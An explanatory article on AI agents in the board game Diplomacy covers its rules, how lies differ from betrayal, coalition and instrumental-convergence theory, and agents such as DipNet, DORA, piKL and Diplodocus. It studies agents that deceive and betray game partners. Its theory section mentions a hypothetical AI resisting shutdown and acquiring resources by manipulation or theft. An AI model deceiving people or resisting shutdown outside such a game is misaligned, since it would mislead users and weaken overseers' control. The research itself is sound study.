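# Alliances, betrayal and negotiation by AI agents playing the board game Diplomacy

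## How the game works and why promises in it are fragile

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe as it was before the First World War. Allan Calhamer designed it in the United States in the 1950s, and people have since played it in person, by post and online. The players negotiate before every turn, but no rule makes them keep their promises. Researchers have written programs for the game since the 1980s. In 2022 Meta's agent Cicero played the full game, including negotiation, at a human level, and since 2025 general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have played it against each other. These agents form and break alliances, perhaps because they work out that it helps them win, or because they reproduce the way people talk and play.

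### The rules

Each player plays one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them are supply centres. A player can keep one unit (an army or a fleet) on the board for each centre they own. Every power starts with three centres and three units, except Russia, which has four of each. The other twelve centres start without an owner. A player who controls 18 centres, one more than half, wins outright.

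Once every centre is owned, a power can grow only by taking centres from others. Calhamer (1975) pointed out in *Introduction to Diplomacy* that losing a centre harms a power in two ways, because it must remove a unit and the captor may raise one.

A game year has two turns, Spring and Fall. Under the official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players talk for half an hour before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one, usually in small private groups. They may say anything they like, and no agreement binds them, even a written one. Then all the players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. The game has no dice, and the only element of chance is the draw for countries. A misled player finds out after the orders are final, and cannot bargain over the retreat because the rules forbid talk until the next turn.

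Centres change hands only after the Fall turn. A unit that enters a centre in Spring and leaves in Fall captures nothing.

Many games end short of 18 centres. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, collected about 156,000 games between people, of which roughly 40% ended in an outright win and 60% in a draw. According to *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), draws are common among experienced players because they combine to stop anyone from reaching 18. The official rules split a draw equally among the survivors and also allow a game to stop after an agreed number of turns, when the player with the most centres wins. AI researchers often use a different formula for unfinished games, which *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) gives as

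$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where $C_i$ is the number of centres that player $i$ holds. The choice of scoring matters a good deal for betrayal. Suppose a game stops with the centres split 10, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2, and one player eliminated. The leader scores 100/238, or 42%. If the leader takes one centre from the second-placed player on the last turn, the score rises to 121/244, or just under 50%. In an equal draw the leader would get a sixth either way, and the theft would earn nothing. Meta's experiments with Cicero used the squared formula and stopped at the end of 1908, eight game years in, according to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022).

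### One attack, with and without a partner

A player can order a unit to hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, or support another unit. A fleet at sea can also carry an army across water (a convoy). All units are equally strong and only one can occupy a province, so a lone attacker can't dislodge a lone defender, and the result is a standoff. A support order breaks the standoff by adding one unit's strength to another's move or defence while the supporting unit stays in place. The two units may belong to different players. The supporting unit must be able to move into the contested province itself, and an attack on it from any other province cuts the support, even if the attack fails.

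In an invented position from Spring 1902, Germany owns Belgium and has an army there. France has an army next door in Burgundy, and England has a fleet in the English Channel. France and England are at peace, and France has left its home port of Brest empty.

If France orders its army in Burgundy to attack the German army in Belgium without support, the forces are equal and neither unit moves. The attack will fail every turn as long as the German army stays put and nobody helps. So France asks England for help, and England orders its fleet in the Channel to support the attack. With two units against one, the French army enters Belgium and the German army retreats to Ruhr. Meanwhile, a second German army has moved from Kiel into Holland.

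France will own Belgium only if its army is still there after the Fall turn. Germany can now attack from Ruhr with support from Holland, two against one. France needs the Channel fleet again, this time to help its army hold Belgium, and England promises to give that order. France cannot check whether England has done so until everyone reveals their orders.

| England's order to the Channel fleet | Result in Belgium | Change in centres after Fall |
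|---|---|---|
| Support the French army in Belgium | Two against two, so the French army stays | France +1, Germany −1, England 0 |
| Hold in the Channel | Two against one, so Germany drives the French army out | None |
| Move to Brest | Two against one, so Germany drives the French army out | England +1, France −1, Germany 0 |

If England just withholds support, France misses the centre it was about to gain, and England's only benefit is a weaker neighbour. England gains a centre and the right to a new unit if it moves to Brest. France then has two fewer centres than if England had kept its word, and has lost one of the three places where it can build.

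But the betrayal also hurts England. It has helped Germany keep Belgium and turned a partner into an enemy, and the other five players have all read England's orders. Calhamer would probably have advised against it. His rule was "Never stab for one unit" (a stab is players' slang for a betrayal), and he recommended a surprise attack only where it would overwhelm the victim and so prevent retaliation. The timing is typical, though, since he noted that players plan such attacks to take their first centres in the Fall turn.

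The fleet that could save Belgium could also take Brest. This kind of risk is common because only units close to the fighting can give support, so an ally who can help is often also in a position to attack. Calhamer's favoured precaution was a pact to keep out of certain border spaces that are not supply centres. A player who breaks such a pact captures nothing on the first move, and the victim has a turn to respond. England and France commonly agree to leave the Channel empty for this reason, at least in the opening. In the example, France gave up that protection in exchange for help.

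### Lies, broken promises, changes of mind and betrayals

Accounts of AI agents playing Diplomacy often treat these four as the same thing. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), for instance, used one language model to pick out the promises in another model's messages and a second to check them against the orders that followed. It reported the share of broken promises as a "betrayal rate", counting a failure to act as a broken promise. The game software also rejected between 6% and 14% of the tested models' orders as invalid. Some of the recorded betrayals may therefore be cases in which a model tried to help but wrote the order incorrectly.

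A lie is a message that states an intention the sender does not have, or a claim the sender does not believe, when sending it. England lies if it promises to support Belgium when it has already decided to move to Brest.

A player breaks a promise by giving an order that contradicts what they told another player, whether or not they intended to break it. Suppose England intends to help France in the Fall turn, as promised, but repeats its Spring order by mistake, supporting a move from Burgundy to Belgium. The French army is already in Belgium, so the order matches no move and has no effect, and England has broken its promise without being dishonest.

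A player may change its mind between sending a message and submitting its orders. Suppose England sincerely promises to support France, then hears that a Russian fleet is making for the North Sea and sends its own fleet there instead. France can plan around the missing support if England warns it in time, but if England keeps quiet, it has broken its promise. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues ran into this problem in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the main paper on Cicero, when they labelled messages from human games with the plans behind them. They could not assume that a player's eventual orders matched the plan behind a message, because the message might have been dishonest or a later conversation might have changed the plan.

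Betrayal means attacking or deserting a player who had reason to count on cooperation. England's move to Brest is a betrayal, and so is deliberately holding in the Channel while Germany retakes Belgium. England doesn't have to lie to do either. Even if England had sent no messages that Fall, the attack on Brest would have been a betrayal, because the peace between them and the support in Spring still gave France reason to expect cooperation.

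A player can also lie without betraying anyone. In an example from the official rulebook, Russia tells Germany that the Russian army in Prussia will leave, then orders it to hold, so two German units that were meant to move up behind it cannot move. Russia lied, but if the two countries were already at war, Germany had no reason to count on Russian cooperation, and there was nothing to betray.

An outsider with the messages and orders can count broken promises, though deciding what qualifies as a promise takes some judgement. Identifying a lie requires knowing what the sender intended at the time, which records of human games seldom show. AI agents sometimes leave more evidence of intent. For example, Duffy and colleagues' software gives each model a private strategic diary, though an entry may not accurately describe what produced the order.

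### Playing with and without messages

The game described so far is full-press Diplomacy, in which players can negotiate freely in private. Experiments with language models usually limit the number of messages. In *AI Diplomacy*, a contest the online publication Every launched in 2025, each model could send up to five messages per negotiation phase, either privately or to everyone. No-press Diplomacy, also called Gunboat, allows no messages at all.

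Players in a no-press game still communicate through their orders. Paquette and colleagues describe how players can propose an alliance by supporting someone else's unit, declare war by placing units for an attack, or suggest a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter. According to a player's comment in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), players often read an early move into another power's home centre as an act of war. No-press players can't lie in words or break a spoken promise, but they can still betray a neighbour, because a run of helpful orders can give that neighbour reason to expect more. No-press games therefore let researchers study alliances separately from language.

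### Why AI researchers took up the game

The agents in this research use a few techniques, including language models. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it generates text by making these predictions repeatedly. Given a written description of the board and the messages so far, it can write both negotiating messages and orders.

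In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number that measures how well things went, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to higher numbers become more likely. Paquette and colleagues gave their no-press agent a point for each supply centre it gained and took one away for each it lost, and averaged this with a reward at the end of the game, which was 34 points for an outright win. The reward did not include loyalty, so the agent could learn loyalty in this phase of training only if it helped the agent gain or keep centres or get a better final result.

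In self-play, the program learns from games against copies of itself. Paquette and colleagues had the same model run all seven powers.

Self-play had produced very strong results in chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and communication has no value. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that in such games, certain self-play methods will in principle find a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. That guarantee doesn't hold in games where players need each other, because a program that trains with copies of itself can develop habits that work among the copies but confuse a human ally.

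Poker with more than two players, at which AI had already beaten experts, is a weaker test of cooperation than Diplomacy. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* that poker players often fold until only two remain, and that the rules strictly prohibit collusion. Diplomacy players almost have to collude. They also have far more options to consider than chess players. Anthony and colleagues estimate that the seven players between them have from $10^{21}$ to $10^{64}$ legal combinations of orders each turn, whereas a chess player has fewer than 100 legal moves.

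Duffy and colleagues add a reason specific to language models. They argue that the game is so open-ended that a model cannot solve it by recalling its training data. This is plausible for the orders, since few positions past the opening will have occurred before in exactly the same form, but less convincing for the negotiation. Offers of alliance, reassurances and excuses recur from game to game, and a model trained on internet text may well have read many of them, along with advice like Calhamer's on when to stab.

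## What theory says about when a player seeking to win should ally and betray

A Diplomacy player who cares only about winning, and not about friendship or keeping their word, would still look for allies on the first turn. Even a power that took all twelve unowned centres would have only 15, or 16 as Russia, so to win it has to take centres from other players. A power with three units can make one supported attack, leaving a single unit to guard everything else. An ally can provide the supporting unit. An ally also helps by staying away, because an army that doesn't have to guard a border can fight somewhere else.

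If one player reaches 18 centres, the other six get nothing, so their quarrels with each other matter less as a leader approaches that number. They can block the leader for as long as they hold 17 centres between them. A player who wants to win therefore needs allies to gain centres, but later has to keep the other players from allying against them.

### Riker's smallest winning coalition

The political scientist William Riker built a general theory on similar reasoning in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). He assumed that politicians want to win, which he considered a more specific motive than wanting power. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a Genuine Science of Politics"*, reconstructs how Riker adapted the game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to reach what he called the size principle, that only coalitions just large enough to win will form. The principle applies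 to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and in which rational players know everything relevant and can compensate each other for support.

To see why, suppose that seven equal players decide by majority, and that the most any of them can lose is $\gamma$. A coalition $S$ with $p$ of the $n$ players can only win what the players outside it lose, so its value is at most

$$v(S) \le (n-p)\gamma$$

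Four players can share up to $3\gamma$, or $0.75\gamma$ each. If they let in a fifth, there is only $2\gamma$ to share and each gets $0.4\gamma$. A coalition of all seven has nobody to take from and is worth nothing. Once four players have a majority, they therefore have a reason to keep others out, and a larger coalition has a reason to expel somebody. Riker thought that Andrew Jackson drove away some of his supporters for this reason after becoming president in 1829, when nearly everyone claimed to belong to his party.

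The same logic had earlier worked against Jackson. When the House of Representatives chose a president in 1825, each of the 24 states had one vote. By Riker's count, Jackson started with 11 states, John Quincy Adams with 7, and William Crawford and Henry Clay with 3 each. Jackson had the largest bloc but no potential allies, because all three rivals were hostile to him. After some states shifted, Adams had 9, Jackson 7, and Crawford and Clay 4 each. Adams and Clay together had 13, a bare majority, so Adams didn't need Crawford. Clay became Secretary of State.

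Diplomacy resembles Riker's model in some ways. The prize is fixed, and players can offer support orders, or agree not to contest centres, in return for help. But Riker's coalitions win together, whereas only one Diplomacy player can reach the 18 centres needed to win. Allies can share a result only by drawing. If the survivors split a draw equally, a three-way draw is worth a third to each player and a two-way draw is worth half. Suppose the last three powers have 15, 13 and 6 centres. The two larger ones would both gain by eliminating the third and drawing, but they would then own all 34 centres, and only a 17–17 split would keep both below 18. Whoever takes one more centre than agreed wins. Riker also found his own coalitions unstable and could not show that the equilibrium he described would generally last.

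Riker's theory is a better source of hypotheses than of proofs. Morgenstern advised Princeton University Press against publishing the book because he thought the game theory was full of misunderstandings. The theory is also hard to test. Riker allowed that players who are unsure of their support will recruit more partners than they need. In one of his examples, a bloc of 48 in a body of 101 needs three more members but makes offers to four or five, in case some refuse. This is sensible and likely to apply to Diplomacy, where orders are secret, but it lets a defender of the theory attribute any oversized alliance to uncertainty.

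Riker did not suppose that Jackson, Adams or Clay had calculated any of this. He claimed only that they acted as if they had.

### Whether other goals would also lead to allies

Winning at Diplomacy is a very specific goal, but Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop many of the same intermediate aims whatever their designers built them to do. He called these aims drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless counteracted. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because it could not play while off, and it would try to acquire resources that would help it play more or better. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis and discussed five aims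 that would help with a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping those goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

Neither list includes allies. Omohundro and Bostrom both discuss dealings with other agents, but neither says that almost any agent would look for partners. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro wrote that a system will be motivated to get resources from others by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. In the abstract of a 2009 talk, *Coopetition in Biology, Economics, and Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that cooperation can arise if two parties' goals help each other, if the parties can avoid getting in each other's way, or if one has compassion for the other. Bostrom pointed out that an agent may miss out on good deals if potential partners don't trust it. It might therefore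 adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, and let others check that it has done so. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) treats this as an exception to the rule that agents protect their existing goals.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists persuading other agents to do what one wants as an aim that would serve many goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, apply the reasoning directly to promises, threats and alliances. In one of their examples, an AI system promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it gains nothing by rewarding her, and if Alice expects this, she won't treat it well. The system would do better if it could change what it wants so that breaking its word would go against its own goals, and let her see the change. They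 add that, other things being equal, anyone choosing an ally would prefer the candidate who cares more about treating allies well.

Extending the argument to allies requires assumptions that the original doesn't. Other agents must control something useful that the agent can't easily get alone or take by force. Their aims must be compatible for long enough to make a deal worthwhile, and each side needs some reason to believe the other. Miller and colleagues accept that an AI system far stronger than everyone around it would not have to worry about how others treat it. No player starts a Diplomacy game in that position. Bostrom warned that other powerful agents complicate his argument in ways nobody yet fully understood.

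Even where allies would be useful, an agent may not seek them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Bostrom's thesis predicts what an agent will do from what would help it reach a goal. Agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. This seems right, and it matters for language models, whose developers may have trained them to be honest as well as to follow an instruction to win. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the view that power (in the everyday sense, not a country on the board) is useful for almost any goal, but also proves that no aim this widely useful can rank all of an agent's options. A general tendency to seek power might therefore lead a player to want an ally, but it wouldn't determine whether to choose France or Germany, or when to betray that ally.

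### When breaking a promise pays

Game theorists have a simple way to work out when a purely self-interested player should betray a partner. Suppose England can gain $g$ centres by breaking a promise this turn. From then on the loss of trust costs it $l$ centres a turn, because it gets less support and has to keep more units at home. Later turns count for less, since the game may end before they arrive, so each further turn has a weight of $d$, a number between 0 and 1. The total later loss is

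$$dl + d^2l + d^3l + \dots = \frac{dl}{1-d}$$

and betrayal pays when

$$g > \frac{dl}{1-d}$$

Suppose the betrayal gains England two centres and then loses it half a centre a turn. If $d$ is 0.9, the later loss is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 4.5 centres, so England should keep its promise. If $d$ is 0.7, the later loss is 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.2 centres, so England should break the promise. The gain and the later loss are equal at $d$ = 0.8.

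Calhamer's advice never to stab for one unit fits this quite well. At $d$ = 0.7, stealing two centres is worthwhile, but stealing one isn't, because the later loss of 1.2 is greater than the gain. His other condition, that the attack should overwhelm the victim, reduces $l$, since a badly weakened neighbour can't retaliate much.

The formula is crude because it treats $g$ as a one-time gain, although a captured centre keeps supporting a unit in later years. It also ignores the possibility that trust recovers, and it assumes that the partnership would otherwise have continued. If England expects France to attack next turn anyway, it has little to lose by attacking now. A potential victim can make betrayal less attractive by raising $l$. Omohundro describes an agent that deters attacks by coming to value revenge, even when taking revenge harms the agent itself, and letting others know it.

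If a player knows which turn is the last, any gain is enough to justify betrayal on that turn, because no later loss can follow. Betrayal can also be worthwhile earlier. If England knows how many turns remain and gives them all full weight, a gain of two centres outweighs a loss of half a centre a turn once three or fewer turns are left. In theory, the same reasoning can apply all the way back to the start of the game. If each partner knows that the other will attack on the last turn, neither has any trust to protect on the turn before, so they attack then instead, and so on. This requires each player to be confident that the other reasons in the same way, and it assumes that only trust holds them together. Two neighbours facing a leader on 16 centres may help each other to the end because either would lose by stopping.

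Miller and colleagues note that a player may give up a short-term gain to build a reputation for honesty that will help in future games. Anonymous play removes that motive. The other players can still see that England attacked France and can punish England until the game ends, but in later games they can't recognise the person who played England. Much the same is true of AI agents that start each game with no memory of earlier ones.

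Everyone reads the orders, so a betrayal can damage England's relations with other players as well as with France. Suppose two other neighbours become more cautious, and England loses another 0.2 centres a turn to each. The loss per turn rises from 0.5 to 0.9. At $d$ = 0.7 the total is now 2.1 centres, which outweighs the gain from a betrayal that would otherwise have been worthwhile. But the news can also help England, if Germany has been hoping for someone to attack France and offers support. Some betrayals never become public. England's orders won't reveal that it passed France's plans to Germany, for example, and Miller and colleagues observe that players are more likely to cheat when others won't notice.

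Complete honesty isn't necessarily the best policy, even for a player who values trust. Miller and colleagues imagine a defender whose castle is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is weak will destroy it, one who knows it is strong will leave it alone, and one who isn't sure will only raid the fields. If everyone knows that the defender can't lie, the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak, so the defender loses it half the time. If the defender might be lying, the attacker can't be sure and always raids the fields, but never destroys the castle. Similarly, if a Diplomacy player known never to lie declines to say whether an attack is coming, others can infer that it probably is. A player trying to win would want allies to rely on certain promises without enemies being able to rely on every statement.

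### Planning, imitation and the positions between them

All of this concerns what a player should do in order to win. An agent might do the same things for another reason.

According to the planning account, an agent allies with or betrays another player because it has calculated that doing so will help it win, and it would have acted differently if the calculation had come out the other way. According to the imitation account, it does so because it reproduces patterns in human text and games. If people had usually behaved differently in such situations, the agent would too, even if the payoffs were the same.

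Many real agents probably fall in between. A program can use a model of human play to suggest plausible moves and then search among them for the most promising one, which is roughly how Cicero chooses its orders. It can also plan its orders but take the wording of its messages from human examples. In that case, the program might have calculated a betrayal even though the reassuring message before it was a stock phrase.

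Language models make it even harder to tell planning from imitation, because they can imitate reasoning as well as behaviour. A model that has read many players' explanations of why they stabbed an ally may write a similar explanation before submitting its own orders. If the orders depend on the conclusion it reaches, the model is planning, even though it learned how from people. If it would have submitted the same orders anyway, the explanation doesn't show that it planned them.

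Reinforcement learning produces another intermediate case. An agent may have learned to attack weak neighbours because that helped it win, and so earned rewards, in training, and may now do it without calculating anything. Unlike a planner, it would keep attacking them, at least for a while, in a game where this no longer helped it win.

### Predictions that could separate the accounts

The two accounts lead to different expectations about what happens when a researcher changes the game, the training or the instructions.

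| Test | If the agent plans | If the agent imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the gain from a betrayal but leave the conversation alone | It betrays more often | Its rate changes only as far as people's would |
| Change the scoring or the announced last turn | The timing and frequency of betrayal shift to suit the new rule | They stay close to what is usual in human games |
| Read its private plans, then alter them | The plan comes before the misleading message, and altering it changes the orders | There is no such plan, or altering it makes no difference |
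| Train it without human data | It still forms alliances and breaks them | It has no pattern to copy, so these behaviours should not appear except by chance |
| Reword the instructions or rename the countries, with the same payoffs | Its choices hardly change | Its choices follow the associations of the new words |

Changing the scoring rule is a good way to test whether an agent plans or copies human play, because the incentives can change while the board stays the same. In the earlier example, a leader on 10 centres could steal one more on the last turn. A planner should steal it under the squared formula but has no reason to in an equal draw. An agent that copies typical human endgames should steal about as often under both rules.

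People also respond to incentives, which weakens the first two tests. Human players are presumably more tempted by two centres than by one, and they know that the last turn is a good time to attack, so an agent that imitates them well enough will show both tendencies. A test with unfamiliar incentives would be more informative. If a researcher announced that Greece counted as four centres, an agent would have few human games to imitate. If it promptly betrayed its ally to take Greece, it would probably have worked out for itself that the extra centres justified the betrayal.

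An agent's private plans need similarly careful interpretation. If it writes "reassure France, then take Brest" in its diary before sending France a friendly message, the entry is better evidence of a lie than the attack alone. Experiments outside Diplomacy have looked for this kind of premeditation. But a language model might write such an entry in imitation of the plotting readers expect in stories about Diplomacy, so the test includes altering the plan.

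The most direct way to rule out imitation is to train agents without any human games, as several research groups have done through self-play. If such an agent cooperates and then betrays, it can't have copied the pattern from people, so pursuing a high score can be enough to produce the behaviour. A language model trained on human writing might still behave that way for a different reason.

Winning alone doesn't show which account is correct. Most of the people whose games and advice an agent learns from were trying to win, and some were very good at it. An agent that closely copies their alliances and betrayals will therefore get much of the benefit without calculating anything, just as Riker's politicians could follow his theory without knowing it. A planner can still lose because it misjudges its neighbours or because the other six players combine against it. An agent may also win mainly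 by coordinating its own units well, while its negotiation adds little. Its wins then wouldn't show whether it chose its allies by calculation, by habit or almost at random.

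## Agents that learn to cooperate and betray without natural language

Players of no-press Diplomacy can't talk to each other, so agents can't learn to make and break alliances from human conversation. The first strong agents copied human orders instead. Later agents added search, self-play and a simple form of negotiation, and each addition changed how they cooperated.

### Copying people's orders

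In 2019 Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network called DipNet to predict human players' orders. Their dataset included about 33,000 no-press games and 105,000 games with private negotiation, but not the text of the messages. DipNet predicts a power's orders one unit at a time, using the board, everyone's orders from the previous turn and the orders it has already chosen for the power's other units. It predicted 61% of individual orders correctly when given the player's earlier orders for that turn, and the complete set correctly 23.5% of the time.

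The previous turn's orders help because they show who has been supporting whom. To see whether DipNet had learned to cooperate, Paquette and colleagues counted how often a unit supported another power's unit, and how often that support was decisive, meaning the attack or defence would have failed without it.

| Players | Share of support orders that went to another power | Share of those that were decisive |
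|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| DipNet, trained on human games | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

Negotiation didn't lead people to support each other more often, but it made their support about three times as likely to be decisive. In no-press games, where players can't exchange messages, some support orders are only signals, so support that wasn't decisive wasn't necessarily a failed attempt to help. DipNet supported other powers half as often as people did, but its support was slightly more likely to be decisive than that of people in no-press games.

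The researchers then trained a version of DipNet through self-play, with rewards for centres and wins, and the decisive share fell by about half. They point out that simple reinforcement learning also fails to find cooperative strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. DipNet had apparently learned to cooperate through imitation, and training it to win made it cooperate less. The self-play version was no weaker, though. It won 14% of games when playing alone against six copies of the original, while the original won 6% when playing alone against six copies of the self-play version.

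Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, trained a similar network on the orders of above-average players and added planning. Their agent SearchBot, the subject of *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, lists some likely sets of orders for each power and simulates combinations of them. Over hundreds or thousands of rounds, it adjusts every power's choices towards an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. It plans only the current turn this way and assumes that every power, including its own, will then play like the network trained on human orders. Its estimate of the later harm from a betrayal therefore comes from human games.

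SearchBot ranked 17th among 901 no-press players on the website webDiplomacy. It averaged a score of 26.6% over 116 anonymous games, compared with 14.3% (one seventh) for an average player.

### Training without human games

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without any human games. DORA started with two neural networks with random weights, one to propose orders and the other to estimate each power's final score. On every turn of its self-play games, it searched for an equilibrium among the proposed orders, usually played it, and adjusted both networks towards the results. Random guesses would rarely have produced good proposals. In one position in the paper, only two of Austria's possible sets of orders dislodge a key unit, and a random choice would find one about once in a million tries. DORA therefore also tested small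 changes to orders it already favoured, altering a few neighbouring units at a time.

The researchers first trained DORA on a two-player version of the game, in which France fights Austria on the usual map. It played 26 games against some of the best human players of this version, who could practise against it beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. A DORA agent trained the same way for the seven-player game did much worse, scoring 11% when it played alone against six copies of SearchBot. An equal share would be about 14%.

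In the two-player game, self-play can lead to a strategy that no opponent beats on average, so DORA doesn't need to know how people play. But DORA only approximated such a strategy, and an opponent that the researchers trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of the time. The human experts didn't find the same weaknesses, even with practice.

With seven players, DORA needs partners who have the same plan. In the earlier position around Belgium, either France can attack with English support or England can attack with French support, and both plans work. If both countries attack, the three units are equally strong and nothing moves, and if both give support, nobody attacks. Copies of DORA that train together can settle on one plan while people have settled on the other. DORA's orders would then fail among people, even though the plan behind them was sound.

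Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, later entered a retrained DORA in a tournament with people. Its average score was 13%, and it came 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Three expert players reviewed some of its games without knowing which agent they were watching. One thought it made fairly good offers of support but misjudged what people were likely to do and failed to allow for vindictiveness. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. As France, it attacked Italy, its only ally. Another expert noticed that it attacked too many players at once, as though this wouldn't turn them against it. Perhaps copies of DORA seldom took revenge when doing so would have lost them centres, so DORA had no reason to learn to guard against it.

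DORA was trained without examples of people supporting or attacking allies, yet it did both. The planning account predicts this behavior, which the imitation account can't easily explain. But the evidence is experts' impressions of seven games each, and neither paper counts how often DORA formed or broke alliances with copies of itself.

### Planning with a pull towards human play

To do well among people, an agent has to predict their moves without being limited to playing as they would. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* introduces piKL, a method that combines a prediction of human play with a calculation of which moves would score best. Cicero uses a version of piKL to choose its orders.

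The method starts with the anchor policy, written $\tau$, which gives the probability that a person would choose each possible action. (An action is a complete set of orders for one power.) The agent then estimates the value $Q(a)$ of each action $a$, meaning the score it can expect if it takes that action, averaged over what the others might do. Finally it looks for the probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximise

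$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The first sum is the agent's expected score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the KL in the method's name), which measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from the human ones. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely take. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the agent is penalised for departing from human play.

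At the maximum, the agent can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. This means that $Q(a) - \lambda\ln(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$ must be the same for every action, and rearranging gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

The agent therefore multiplies the probability that a human would take each action by a factor that grows with the action's value, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

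Suppose England has an understanding with France. In similar positions people have kept to such understandings 90% of the time, so keeping it has an anchor probability of 0.9 and betrayal has 0.1. England can expect a score of 0.30 if it keeps the agreement and 0.36 if it betrays France. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the two weights are

$$0.9 \times e^{3.0} = 18.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 \times e^{3.6} = 3.7$$

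so England betrays France with probability 3.7/21.7, or about 17%. With $\lambda$ = 0.01, the exponents become 30 and 36. Betrayal is now favoured by a factor of $e^6$, about 403, which easily outweighs the human preference of nine to one, and its probability rises to 98%.

| $\lambda$ | Probability of betrayal |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10%, the same as people |
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.027 | About 50% |
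| 0.01 | 98% |
| 0.001 | Practically 100% |

The position, the human data and the estimated scores are the same in every row. Changing $\lambda$ shifts the agent between imitation and planning, so for an agent built this way, the choice between the two accounts depends largely on a number that its designers set.

The anchor policy still matters when $\lambda$ is very small. If two actions have the same value, their exponential factors are equal, and the agent chooses between them in the same proportions as people do. This helps with the problem that made DORA fail. For example, if the score is the same whether France or England leads the attack on Belgium, a piKL agent will tend to follow the human custom.

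The value of each power's action depends on what the other powers choose at the same time, so the agent runs the calculation for all seven over many rounds. In each round it draws an action for every power from that power's current probabilities, updates its running estimates of what each alternative would have scored, and recalculates the probabilities. An extra term in the formula keeps the probabilities from swinging too far in the early rounds and shrinks as the rounds go on.

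### Diplodocus against people

Diplodocus, the agent that Bakhtin and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the method with different values of $\lambda$ for predicting play and for choosing its own orders. To predict what the players will do, it draws each one's $\lambda$ at random from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, because some may play by habit and others may calculate more. It then chooses its own orders with $\lambda$ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 to get more varied and human-like openings. At 0.0001, a gain of a tenth of a percentage point in expected score is enough to outweigh a human preference of 10,000 to one for a different move. Diplodocus therefore uses human data mainly to predict the other players, and its own choices are very close to pure planning.

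The researchers also used this method during self-play, so the agent learned to estimate how a position will turn out if the players are competent and reasonably humanlike. They trained two versions, Low and High, named for the values of $\lambda$ used in training. For comparison, they trained BRBot, a planner trained as if everyone else followed the anchor policy.

They tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which power it ran. The game could end at random in any year from 1909 onwards. Players knew the odds but not the year, so none of them could be sure which turn was the last and save a betrayal for it. (The contractor running the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned.)

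| Player | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| Highest-rated person | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

Diplodocus played at an expert level and was clearly much better than DORA, but the margins of error are too wide to show that it was better than the best people, or even than BRBot.

The three experts who reviewed DORA also judged the other agents. Each most wanted a version of Diplodocus as a partner, but they disagreed about which version and about how cooperative the two versions were. One praised Diplodocus-Low for supporting other players' units, but observed that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn and often undid its own good work. Another found Diplodocus-Low poor at cooperating and preferred Diplodocus-High, which left weak allies alone even when its neighbouring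 units could easily have taken their centres. The first expert complained that BRBot signalled friendship to everyone, which made the signals meaningless, and then attacked whenever it had an opening.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, describes playing against Diplodocus in *AI Finds A Way*. People normally build armies as Germany, but Diplodocus built fleets and went for Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weakly defended. Most people playing France didn't attack because they didn't see a Germany full of fleets as a threat. In one game as England, Diplodocus abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units, then fought its way back and finished in a very strong position.

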